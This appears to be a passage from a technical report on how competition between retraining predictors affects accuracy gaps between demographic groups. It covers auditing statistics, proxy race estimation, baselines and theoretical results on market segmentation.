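With 18 predictors and α = 4, Kwon and colleagues found that predictors 1 and 5 had specialised so strongly in one income class that they were much less accurate than their rivals on the other. Predictors therefore do specialise by class on this dataset under the same choice rule.

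We can estimate the difference by sex that this would produce. If a predictor treats the sexes alike within each class, its score for men minus its score for women is 0.19 times the result of subtracting its score for low earners from its score for high earners. The 0.19 is the difference between the shares of men (30%) and women (11%) who are high earners. A predictor that is 20 points above average on high earners and 20 points below on low earners would score 7.6 points higher for men than for women. The two heatmaps come from different simulations, so we can't combine them to see whether this explains the specialists in men and women that Ginart and colleagues reported.

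A rerun could save the accuracy for each of the four combinations of sex and true label. There would be evidence of specialisation by sex if, among people with the same true label, one predictor's difference-from-average score were higher for women and a rival's were higher for men.

### Differences that remain within a class

Splitting the table by true label removes the effect of unequal class shares, but women and men with the same true label may still differ in their features. Suppose a predictor labels graduates "high earner" and everyone else "low earner". In both sexes, 60% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates are high earners, but 40% of men and only 20% of women are graduates. If education is the only feature, no predictor can be more accurate for either sex. This predictor gives men and women with the same education the same label, yet it correctly labels 80% of high-earning men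 and only 60% of high-earning women, because a larger share of the high-earning women are non-graduates.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this is a general problem. They find that even ideal predictors, which make the best possible use of the features, usually have unequal accuracy across groups. Comparing people with the same true label removes the inequality only if people with the same label have the same mix of features in every group and the predictor doesn't use group membership. Predictors A and B meet both conditions by construction, but the graduate example doesn't meet the first.

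Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison to find the source of a gap. They reweight the whole population so that some characteristic is distributed as it is in the group, then compare the predictor's accuracy on the reweighted population with its accuracy on the group. If the two match, the characteristic accounts for the group's different accuracy. In the graduate example, reweighting the population to have the same share of graduates as women do would produce exactly the women's accuracy. In their tests on census data, features explained more of the accuracy differences between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

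A match doesn't mean the predictor is good. Pfohl and colleagues point out that an extremely poor predictor that ignores group membership can pass if the features relate to the label in the same way in every group. A match also doesn't make the errors harmless, since the high-earning women without degrees would still lose their loans.

Comparing competing predictors within one row avoids part of the difficulty. Every predictor is tested on the same high-earning women, so the mix of features among those women can't on its own explain why one predictor correctly identifies more of them than another. The mix can still help explain how the difference arose, because a predictor that relies on education and one that relies on working hours could correctly identify very different shares of high-earning women, even if neither uses sex.

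### Groups defined by two attributes

Checking sex and race separately can miss a disparity altogether. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the population, with equal shares of high earners:

| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 70% | 90% |
| Black men | 90% | 70% |
| White women | 90% | 70% |
| White men | 70% | 90% |

Both predictors are 80% accurate for women, men, Black people and white people. Heatmaps by sex and by race would both be white, although the predictors differ by 20 points on every combined group. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes more generally that matching a model's rates on each attribute separately can leave a gap of any size between the combined groups.

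Real gaps of this kind can occur in large groups. Al Noman and colleagues' model identified about 75% of deaths among white patients overall. When they divided these patients by sex and insurance, the share ranged from 68% to 78% across four groups of 543 to 817 people.

Each added attribute makes the groups smaller, which makes the estimates less certain. Combining ethnicity, sex and insurance produced 30 groups, half of them with fewer than 46 patients. The share of deaths the model recognised is calculated only from patients who died, so even a fairly large group can provide very little evidence. The model recognised 17 of 18 deaths among 113 Black women with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, but only 2 of 5 among 106 Black women in the "Other" insurance category. The 95% ranges, calculated with the Wilson method that the paper uses for its error bars, are 74%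 to 99% for the Medicare group and 12% to 77% for the "Other" group. The ranges overlap slightly, even though the estimates differ by 54 percentage points.

The crossed table for Adult has the same weakness. Only 3.6% of the records in Adult describe high-earning women, so a test sample of 3,000 would contain about 110 of them, even before they are divided by race.

Some groups are too small for even the most extreme result to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a resolution limit and calculate it for rates of favourable decisions. If 90% of the population is refused, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before its treatment differs significantly from everyone else's. If only 30% is refused, six refusals in a group of ten are enough.

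Auditors often leave out small groups for this reason. Tomar drops any with fewer than 25 test records, and the software toolbox *meval* (2025) lets users set their own minimum. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but Tomar notes that the city's rules allow auditors to exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The smallest racial group in the commuting simulation by Dean and colleagues, with 1.2% of the population, could be excluded under that rule.

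Leaving out a small group can make worst-group accuracy look better than it is, since that group may have the lowest accuracy. Another option is to keep small groups but pull their estimates towards the average for people with the same true label, as *MESD* does. This prevents a few chance errors from making the disparity look large, but it also makes a small group that does get poor predictions look more typical. Readers can judge for themselves if an audit reports how many people it left out and the raw counts for small groups.

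Even among the groups that remain, the worst-off group often changes between runs of the same audit. Tomar repeated an audit with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of records. The worst-off race-by-sex group differed in 58.4% of the comparisons between two runs of an uncorrected model.

### When group membership is not recorded

All of these measures require knowing which group each person belongs to. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that this applies to equal opportunity and equalised odds as well as to simpler measures. Many firms don't have this information. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Those who answered may not be typical.

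LinkedIn therefore estimates race from surname and location. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on the racial make-up of surnames and of areas, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six categories. Every member then counts partly towards every group. Applied to accuracy, the formula is

Q(j, g) ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ(g)·cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ pᵢ(g)

where pᵢ(g) is the probability that person i belongs to group g, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if predictor j is right about that person and 0 if it is wrong. To fill in a row of the crossed table, both sums should include only people with the relevant true label.

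LinkedIn uses this approach on its live ranking systems, with encryption so that neither of the two teams involved sees both the race estimates and the model's results. One of its tests subtracts the lowest group false positive rate from the highest. But Osoba and colleagues divide false positives by everyone in the group, instead of only by the people whose true label is negative, so the result depends on the group's share of positives. Predictor B wrongly labels 20% of low earners of either sex, but LinkedIn's formula would give it a false positive rate of 17.8% for women and 14% for men. That 3.8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of low earners in each group.

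A simpler approach is to assign everyone to their most likely group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, show that this shrinks the measured gap. Suppose there are two groups, and that within an area, people in the same group have the same average outcome whatever their surname. Then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of people wrongly assigned to each group.

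Weighting by probability doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose half the people in an area have surnames that make them 80% likely to belong to group 1, and the other half have surnames that make them 80% likely to belong to group 2. A predictor is right for 70% of group 1 and 90% of group 2, regardless of surname. An auditor who can see only surnames would find accuracy of 74% for the first half and 86% for the second.

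| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Assign each person to the likelier group | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| Weight each person by probability | 76.4% | 83.6% | 7.2 points |

Weighting does worse here because it assumes that people with the same type of surname have the same chance of a correct prediction, whatever their group. If that were true, the gap would be 7.2 points. If surname instead makes no difference to accuracy within each group, the auditor can recover the true figures by solving 0.8a + 0.2b = 74 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 86, where a and b are the accuracies for the two groups. The observations are consistent with both assumptions, so the estimated gap depends on which one the auditor makes, and the auditor can't check either without knowing some people's real group. Chasalow and colleagues consider the second assumption more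 plausible in many cases and recommend BIRDiE, a correction method that relies on it.

Probabilities are more useful for counting people. Chasalow and colleagues found that, among Florida voters who had stated their race, assigning each person to the most likely racial group overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

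These errors matter less for ranking predictors than for measuring the size of a gap. If surname makes no difference within a group, assigning people to groups shrinks every predictor's gap by the same factor, so the predictor with the largest measured gap also has the largest true gap. But *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites earlier work in which disparity estimates were highly sensitive to arbitrary choices, such as the probability threshold for assigning someone to a group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a predictor can give equal results across the guessed groups but unequal results across the real ones.

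An auditor can calculate the range of gaps consistent with the available data without guessing. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a public census that records occupation and ethnicity together. They list the possible combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both datasets, and calculate the gap in approval rates for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, each with only three yes-or-no variables, the true gap always fell within the range.

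The range can be too wide to be useful, though. Suppose half of a population are office workers and half are manual workers, and a predictor is right for 90% of the office workers and 70% of the manual workers. Suppose also that 20% of the office workers and 40% of the manual workers belong to an ethnic minority. If accuracy within each occupation doesn't depend on ethnicity, the predictor is right for 77% of the minority. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. The range is narrow only if occupation nearly determines either a person's ethnicity or whether the predictor is right about them.

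## How can the effect of competition be told apart from chance and other causes?

Small test samples, luck in training and differences between the groups can all produce accuracy gaps without any competition, so a table of accuracies by group can't show whether competition caused them. To isolate the effect of competition, we need to compare the market with a second one that differs only in whose records the predictors receive. Researchers can build this second market in a simulation, but an auditor of a real market usually can't.

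### A baseline with the same amount of data

Comparing a market of eight predictors with a single predictor that serves everybody does not isolate the effect of competition, because each of the eight also has less training data. According to the settings in their appendix, Ginart and colleagues started each neural network on the Adult dataset with three records and ran the competition for 4,000 rounds. Eight networks therefore received an average of 500 more records each, about 165 of them from women, whereas a single network would have received all 4,000. The eight would probably be less accurate even if their records were drawn at random, and the shortage of data might reduce accuracy more for women because they are the smaller group.

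The no-competition baseline avoids this problem by keeping the number of predictors and the number of records the same. Ginart and colleagues call it the "α = 0 baseline" in their text, but the caption of their graph describes something slightly different from setting α to 0:

| Simulation | Who wins the round | Whose record the winner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The predictor the user chooses, usually a correct one | The user's |
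| No-competition baseline | The predictor the user chooses, usually a correct one | A random person's |
| α = 0 | A random predictor | The user's, which amounts to a random person's |

In the baseline, a more accurate predictor still wins more users and so gains more data. Suppose predictor A is right for 80% of the population and B for 60%. At α = 2, A wins 57.6% of users. If those accuracies held for 10,000 rounds, A would gain 5,760 random records and B 4,240. At α = 0, each would gain about 5,000.

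The difference between the competition and the baseline is therefore the effect of biased records, and the difference between the baseline and α = 0 is the effect of unequal amounts of data. Comparing the competition with α = 0 captures both effects, so it shows whether selective users create a disparity in any way. The Adult heatmap for men and women allows only this comparison, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from biased records.

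The baseline isn't a perfect match either. Its predictors learn from different records, so they may win different numbers of users than the competing predictors did. A stricter baseline would copy the list of winners from the competition and give each winner a random record in the same round.

Ginart and colleagues' theorems compare competing predictors with a single predictor, but the number of rounds grows without limit, so no predictor runs short of data.

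### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose a predictor is right for 85% of all women, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or 1.1 points. If eight predictors all had this true accuracy and made independent errors, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 3.2 points on average. The highest would be about 1.6 points above the mean, and a heatmap would show this chance difference.

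The problem is worse in the table that crosses sex with true label. For the 110 or so high-earning women in a test sample of 3,000 from Adult, the standard error at 60% accuracy is 4.7 points, and eight predictors with the same underlying accuracy would differ by about 13 points from best to worst by chance. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that accuracy and similar measures also fluctuate as a small group grows, because each person has a large effect on the result. In a group of ten, one more error lowers accuracy by ten points.

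### Comparing predictors on the same people

Predictors tested on the same people tend to find the same cases hard, so their errors are seldom independent. A paired comparison uses this by counting only the people on whom two predictors disagree. Suppose A is right for 870 of 1,000 women and B for 850:

| | Only A is right | Only B is right | Standard error of the 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
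| Separate samples of 1,000 women | Unknown | Unknown | 1.55 points |
| Same women, similar errors | 40 | 20 | 0.77 points |
| Same women, nearly independent errors | 130 | 110 | 1.55 points |

In the middle row, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the predictors were equally good. In the other rows, the difference could easily be due to chance. Pairing therefore helps least when the predictors make very different errors, as they do when they specialise.

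The gain from pairing also varies in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a set of 164 programming problems, pairing typically cuts the standard error of the difference between two language models from 6 points to 4. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions and found that 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly whether or not the test used pairing.

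The bootstrap measures the same uncertainty without a formula. An auditor draws 1,000 women at random from the 1,000 tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After repeating this thousands of times, the auditor takes the middle 95% of the results as a range for the true value. Each woman's results from all eight predictors have to stay together, since otherwise the resampling loses the pairing between predictors.

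The auditor should also sample people rather than records. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for test items that come in related clusters, such as several questions about one passage. Postures is an extreme case, with about 6,500 recordings per person. Even a correlation of 0.01 between a predictor's results on two recordings of the same person would make the true standard error about eight times what the ordinary formula gives.

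### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight predictors form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair for each sex takes 56 tests. Even if no predictors really differed, a 5% threshold would produce an average of 2.8 false alarms. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, uncorrected tests showed at least one difference 19% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 56 comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.09%, so the 2-point lead in the middle row above would no longer count as significant. In the comparison of six language models, only three of the five significant pairs remained significant after the correction. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether any of the models differ, and comparing pairs only if that test finds a difference.

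Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate margins of error that hold for every group at once. In each resample they record the largest error in any group, scaled so that small groups don't dominate, and then base every group's margin on the 95th percentile of those largest errors. This makes the margins wider: for a cell with 1,000 women and 85% accuracy, the margin would grow from 2.2 points to about 3.3 in a table of sixteen independent cells.

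An auditor who only wants a list of groups to investigate can accept some false alarms. Cherian and Candès also offer a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups, and they set the limit to 10% in an audit of 58 groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that avoids resampling. In simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true disparity at closer to the intended rate than bootstrap intervals did, and took far less time to compute.

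However, Tang and colleagues also issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval includes zero. This makes a certificate more likely when the sample is small, because small samples produce wide intervals, which nearly always include zero. If the interval runs from 12 points worse to 10 points better, the auditor has learned very little. It is safer to certify a group only when the whole interval lies within a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as 3 points.

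Very small groups need different methods. If a predictor is right for all five members of a group, the usual formula and the bootstrap both give a standard error of zero. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when any count is below 30. If applied to accuracy with their default assumptions, that method would give this group a range of 54% to nearly 100%.

### Repeating the whole market

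These methods treat the trained predictors as fixed, so they measure chance variation from who is in the test sample, but not from the seed data, the order in which users arrived or the choices those users made. To measure variation from those other sources, researchers have to rerun the competition from the start.

Randomness in training can change a fairness result even without competition. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a network 50 times on the same census records to predict incomes above $50,000. The difference in error rates between men and women varied widely from run to run, while overall performance barely changed. Most of the variation came from the order of the records during training, and very little from the network's initial weights. The competing networks on Adult also shuffled their records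 each time they retrained, so the heatmap for men and women includes this random variation too.

Repeated runs don't replace the methods above. Wang points out that repeated runs on one set of test questions don't measure the error from the choice of questions. Likewise, if researchers ran 30 markets but tested them all on the same 110 high-earning women, the results could agree closely and still be wrong about high-earning women in general.

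A good experiment would include perhaps 30 competitions and 30 baselines, each with new seed data and new users. Kwon and colleagues repeated each of their competitions 30 times. The eight predictors in a market aren't independent, because they compete for the same users, so the analysis should calculate one figure per market and count it as one observation.

Suppose the spread between the best and worst predictor for women averages 6.0 points in the competitions, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and 3.5 points in the baselines, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The effect of biased records is then the difference, 2.5 points, with a 95% range of about 1.7 to 3.3. Reporting 6.0 points as the effect would more than double the estimate, because it includes the 3.5 points also found in the baselines.

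Researchers can't average the heatmaps cell by cell across runs, though, because all the predictors use the same algorithm and, as Ginart and colleagues note, their numbering is arbitrary. Predictor 4 might specialise in men in one run and in women in the next, so its average score over many runs would be close to zero even if it specialised strongly in each one.

Statistics that don't depend on how the predictors are numbered avoid this problem. Examples are the spread for each group, the lowest accuracy in the table, and the share of people on whom two randomly chosen predictors disagree. Another option is to number the predictors by something known before the competition. If predictor 1 is always the one whose seed data made it most accurate for men relative to women, averaging over runs shows whether early leads tend to last.

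Picking the most specialised predictor in each run introduces another bias, because its lead is partly due to chance. Researchers can use half of the people in the test set to pick the predictor that looks best for men, and the other half to measure its lead. A lead due only to chance in the first half will average zero in the second.

### Why a firm's own users are the wrong test set

The people a firm's predictor fails have mostly gone to a rival, so testing it on the firm's own users would miss most of them. The firm may be inclined to test it that way because it has plenty of data on those users.

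In the earlier market at α = 2, where A is right for 80% of men and 60% of women and B is the reverse, A gets the following results among 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | A's accuracy for everyone | People who choose A | A's accuracy for its own users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 576 | 522 of 576 (91%) |
| Women | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 424 | 346 of 424 (82%) |
| Total | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,000 | 868 of 1,000 (87%) |

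Testing A only on its own users overstates its accuracy by 17 percentage points and shrinks the measured gap between men and women from 20 points to 9. The test data leave out the 576 women who chose B, and A would have been right for only 44% of them.

The distortion grows as users more reliably choose a correct predictor. If they always chose one when it was available, A would be correct for 93% of its male users and 90% of its female users. The gap would almost disappear, even though A would still be wrong for 40% of all women.

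*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* proves that a competing learner's average error on the whole population can be arbitrarily large, even when it makes no errors on the people who prefer it and a single model exists that would serve everyone well. The proof covers markets where at least half of choices follow habit.

It is difficult to correct for this statistically by giving more weight to the kinds of user who rarely choose A, because a woman's chance of choosing A depends on whether A and B are right about her, and A's firm doesn't know what B predicted. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both the true label and the features, a model can be ideal for the selected people and still be systematically wrong about everyone else. They warn that accuracy comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people are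 selected.

Pooling test records from all the firms would solve most of the problem, because the data would then include everyone who left A for B. The auditor would have to run every predictor on the pooled records, and would still miss people who use none of the services.

### Other causes of a gap between groups

Even with a fair test set and plenty of repeated runs, a gap may have a cause other than competition. A different comparison separates each cause:

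| Other cause | Comparison that separates it from competition |
|---|---|
| Fewer records of women | Random records, in the same numbers of men and women that the predictor won |
| Less accurate labels for women | The competition and the baseline again, with independently checked labels |
| Different shares of high earners | Accuracy for each combination of sex and true label |
| Features that predict less well for women | One model trained on larger and larger random samples |

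Sample size is the hardest of these causes to separate from competition, because competition changes how much data a predictor gets from each group. In the earlier example with Adult's mix of men and women, A's next batch was 73% male, compared with 67% of the population. If researchers rebalanced A's data by sex and the gap vanished, it would be a mistake to conclude that competition had no effect, because rebalancing would have removed part of that effect.

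A third simulation, which gives A randomly chosen men and women in the ratio 73 to 27, can show how the effect arises. The difference between its results and the baseline is the effect of having fewer women, and the difference between its results and those of the competition is the effect of which women stay. The second effect could be large even if the first is small, because the women who stay are mostly those A already gets right.

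Two groups can have unequal errors even when the data include equal numbers of samples from each. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share a model, the same inaccuracy in estimating the model from limited data can raise one group's prediction error more than the other's, because the groups have different features.

Wrong labels can produce a gap between groups that looks like specialisation, but this gap should also appear in the baseline. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with image classifiers in which a random 25% of one group's positive cases were relabelled as negative. When the groups were easy to tell apart in the images, performance fell more for the mislabelled group. When they were hard to tell apart, performance didn't fall significantly, because the model could still learn the right pattern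 from the other group.

**Features.** *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a group's error into three parts. Bias arises when the model isn't flexible enough, variance when it is too sensitive to the particular records it was trained on, and noise when the features don't determine the label. More records reduce variance, but only additional features can reduce noise. If women's accuracy levels off below men's as a flexible model is trained on more records, poor features are a likely reason.

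This test works only with randomly sampled records. Competitive selection can also leave an error that more data doesn't remove, so a firm that studied its own users' records could wrongly attribute that error to its features.

Even features that are equally unreliable for everyone can cause a gap. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a regression in which every person's features contain the same amount of random noise. The noise flattens the line that the regression fits, and the resulting errors differ between groups whose averages, sizes or variances differ.

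In a simulation where all the predictors use the same algorithm and features, these causes are present in both the competition and the baseline, so the relevant measure is how much the gap changes between the two. For example, a predictor in the baseline might be right for 93% of women and 83% of men, a gap of 10 points, while a specialist in the competition is right for 90% of women and 86% of men, a gap of 4 points. Competition has then moved the gap 6 points in men's favour, although the specialist is still more accurate for women.

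### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor without access to the firms' models or data can still recruit a random panel of people whose true labels are known and submit the same cases to every service. The auditor can then use the method of Cherian and Candès, which requires only the predictions for the panel, to reliably estimate how much the services differ for each group.

The panel has to be fairly large. Suppose exactly one of two predictors is right for 24% of women, and the predictors' true accuracies for women differ by 5 percentage points. An auditor would need about 750 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single planned comparison, and about 1,650 if it were one of 56 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction.

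This would not show that competition caused the difference. Real firms use different algorithms and features, buy different data and advertise to different people, so two services could favour opposite groups even if neither had learned from its users. The simulations rule out this explanation by giving every predictor the same algorithm.

Audits before and after a rival enters the market would provide better evidence, especially if the auditor could compare the results with those from a similar market that no rival entered. But the population may change between audits. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers tests for finding a subgroup for which a model's accuracy has changed a lot, and for checking whether the subgroup's features changed or the relationship between features and outcomes changed. If accuracy for women fell because their jobs changed, the rival may not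 have contributed to the drop.

An auditor with a firm's training records and code could also reproduce the baseline for that firm. The auditor would train the firm's algorithm once on the records it collected from its users and once on the same number of random records from the population, then test both versions on the panel. Repeating this with different samples would show how much the selection of users affects the model for each group. But advertising or location may also make the records unrepresentative, so this measures the effect of all selection, not only the part due to users seeking accuracy.

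The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which some users choose a service and others receive one at random. Companies run randomised tests of recommendation algorithms, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that running two algorithms in complete isolation is often infeasible. If the algorithms share training data, each one's performance depends partly on the users assigned to the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this dependence in a large test on a global recommender system.

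One design keeps each algorithm's data separate, which reduces the bias but leaves each algorithm with less to learn from. An experiment on competition would face the same trade-off, because each service would need one copy that learns only from users who chose the service and another that learns only from users assigned to it at random, with the same number of records for each.

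## Does the specialisation last, and can a small group be left out?

A simulation of a few thousand rounds can't show whether specialised predictors would become alike again if the competition lasted longer, so several groups of researchers have studied the long run mathematically. They found markets in which predictors stay different for ever, and in which a predictor never learns to serve a small group, however many people use it. They also found markets in which every firm offers the same predictor, which suits the majority. All of this evidence comes from theory and simulation.

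### When the seed data miss a group

The simplest case, from Ginart and colleagues, is a population with a common type of person and a rare type. The two types have different features and labels, and the features completely determine the label, so a predictor with records of both types can be right about everyone. The rare type can represent a small group whose correct label differs from the majority's.

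Each predictor starts with s seed records, and the rare type makes up 1/s of the population. With 10 seed records, for example, the rare type is 10% of the population, and the chance that a predictor starts with no records of that type is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Its seed data then contain only the majority's label, so it gives that label to everyone and is wrong about every member of the rare type.

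Suppose a rival's seed data do include a member of the group, and that users choose perfectly (α is infinite), so nobody picks a wrong predictor when a right one is available. Every member of the group then chooses the rival, and the first predictor never receives a record that could correct it. After a million rounds, it still makes wrong predictions for 10% of the population. A predictor with no competitors would soon receive a record from the group and stop making errors. Ginart and colleagues conclude that the ratio of the competing predictors' average error to the error of a predictor without competitors grows without limit.

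The same thing happens if neither of two predictors has a member of the group in its seed data. The first member to arrive picks a predictor at random, that predictor learns the right label, and all later members choose it. Both predictors learn about the group only if both had a member in their seed data, which happens 42% of the time.

The members of the group still get correct predictions even though one predictor leaves them out, because they all use the other one, which is right about them. But they depend on a single firm, and if it closed, its rival would have no records of them.

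The result depends on users always choosing the right one of the two predictors. At α = 2, 12% of the group's members would choose the wrong one. On average, that predictor would receive its first record from the group after about eight members had arrived. If it is a nearest-neighbour model, it would predict correctly for the group from then on.

It also depends on the group having a different correct label. A model trained only on men can still label women correctly if the rule it learned also holds for them.

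More seed data make the problem rarer, but small groups need a lot of it. The chance that a random seed sample contains nobody from the group is:

| Seed records | Group of 10% | Group of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group, a firm needs a total of about three divided by the group's share of the population. That is 30 records for a group of 10% and 300 for a group of 1%. One member's record is enough in this construction only because all members of the group are identical, and a firm would need many more for a real group.

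### Differences that last despite users' mistakes

When the features don't determine the label, predictors can stay different forever, even if users sometimes choose badly. In the earlier example, predictors C and D kept predicting different labels for people with identical survey answers because each attracted mostly people who fitted its label. Ginart and colleagues' second theorem covers this situation. Their proof treats the balance of labels in each predictor's data as a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at random.

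Suppose 30% of the people with these answers are high earners. The best single label for this group is "low earner", which is wrong 30% of the time. By chance, C's seed data includes one more high earner than low earners from this group, so C labels everyone in it "high earner". D's seed data includes one more low earner than high earners from the group, so D labels everyone in it "low earner".

At α = 2, each new arrival has a 26.4% chance of being a high earner who chooses C and an 8.3% chance of being a low earner who chooses C. C's majority of high earners therefore tends to grow, although an early run of low earners could still erase it. The chance of that ever happening is 8.3 divided by 26.4, or 32%, while the chance that D loses its majority of low earners is 6%. So there is a 64% chance that neither predictor ever changes its label, in which case C stays wrong about 70% of these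 people.

Seed data give strong protection here. With 11 seed records, about 8% of predictors would start with a majority of high earners, and with 101 records almost none would. In Ginart and colleagues' general bound, the guaranteed penalty also shrinks very quickly as seed data increase, and it grows as users become more selective.

They also prove results for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Some penalty remains whenever α is above zero, and it shrinks more slowly with seed data, so they suggest that seed data may protect these models less. If users choose perfectly and there are many predictors, the average squared error on the whole population can be nearly double that of a single predictor.

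For example, suppose people with identical features have incomes spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. The best single prediction is $50,000. With four competing predictors, each person chooses the one closest to their own income, and each predictor moves to the average income of the people who chose it. The predictions settle at $12,500, $37,500, $62,500 and $87,500. When the four predictors are tested on everyone, their average squared error is 94% higher than that of the single prediction. Yet every user is within $12,500 of the prediction they chose, while the single prediction was off by up to $50,000. The specialisation lasts because it benefits users, provided they can tell which prediction is closest.

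### Why each group ends up with one service

The proofs so far use populations that Ginart and colleagues built to show what can go wrong. Dean and colleagues study more generally what happens when several learners (services that keep retraining) share a population made up of groups. As in their commuting simulation, groups move towards the learners that are more accurate for them, and learners adjust to their current users. Neither groups nor learners plan ahead, and the learners have no information about who belongs to which group.

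Their main tool is total risk. The risk of a learner for a group is its average loss on that group's members, and total risk is the average loss that all users experience with the learners they actually use:

total risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢ · wᵢⱼ · Rᵢⱼ

where bᵢ is group i's share of the population, wᵢⱼ is the share of group i that uses learner j, and Rᵢⱼ is the risk of learner j for group i.

Total risk never rises. When users move to learners that are better for them, their average loss falls while the models stay the same. When a learner retrains, the average loss of its users falls while the users stay where they are. Both steps lower the same sum. For example, suppose that two groups of equal size need different predictions, 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and that loss is the squared distance from the right prediction:

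| Step | Predictions of the two learners | Share of each group using the closer learner | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% | 0.26 |
| Users move | 0.4 and 0.6 | 75% | 0.21 |
| Learners retrain | 0.25 and 0.75 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Users move | 0.25 and 0.75 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Learners retrain | 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |

If this continues, the market becomes segmented and total risk reaches zero. Dean and colleagues prove that a segmented market is stable, meaning it returns to where it was after a small disturbance, if every group strictly prefers the learner it has. It isn't stable if any group would be better off with another learner.

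A group split between two learners is nearly always unstable. If one learner is better for the group, members move to it. If both are equally good, a few members may still move to the first by chance. The first learner then has more of the group's records and the second has fewer, so the first becomes better for the group and more members move to it.

The exception is a group for which both learners already have the best possible model. Extra records then change neither model, so the group can stay divided between the learners. Dean and colleagues call this outcome balanced and show that an arbitrarily small change in what the groups need can destroy it.

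In their simulation of six racial groups and three learners, total risk fell throughout, as the theory predicts, but the errors of individual groups and learners did not all fall steadily. The proofs leave out chance variation from finite samples, but the main properties still held when the researchers added noise to simulations with artificial groups.

A "group" in the theorem can be a demographic group, a single person or a type of task, so the theorem doesn't show that markets divide by race or sex. Segmentation requires that everyone eventually chooses learners by accuracy. If a fifth of a group always stayed with one learner out of habit, total risk would still never rise, but the group might remain divided between learners.

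### A stable market can serve a small group badly

Falling total risk sounds reassuring, but the process can stop at a poor outcome. Dean and colleagues give an example with three groups and two learners. With groups of 45%, 45% and 10% that need the predictions 0, 1 and 5, two different divisions are stable:

| Group | Share of population | Right prediction | Risk if the small group has its own learner | Risk if the small group shares with the second group |
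|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second | 45% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Small | 10% | 5 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Total risk | | | 0.225 | 1.31 |

In the poor outcome, one learner predicts 0 for the first group. The other serves the remaining two groups and predicts their average, 1.73, which is much closer to what the larger of the two needs. The small group can't gain by switching, because the other learner is even worse for it, and the second group has no reason to switch either. Total risk therefore stays almost six times as high as necessary, and most of it falls on the small group.

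Finding the division with the lowest total risk is the same problem as k-means clustering, which sorts data into a fixed number of clusters around central points. This problem is computationally hard in general, so Dean and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect that learners and users who react only to current conditions will usually find the best division.

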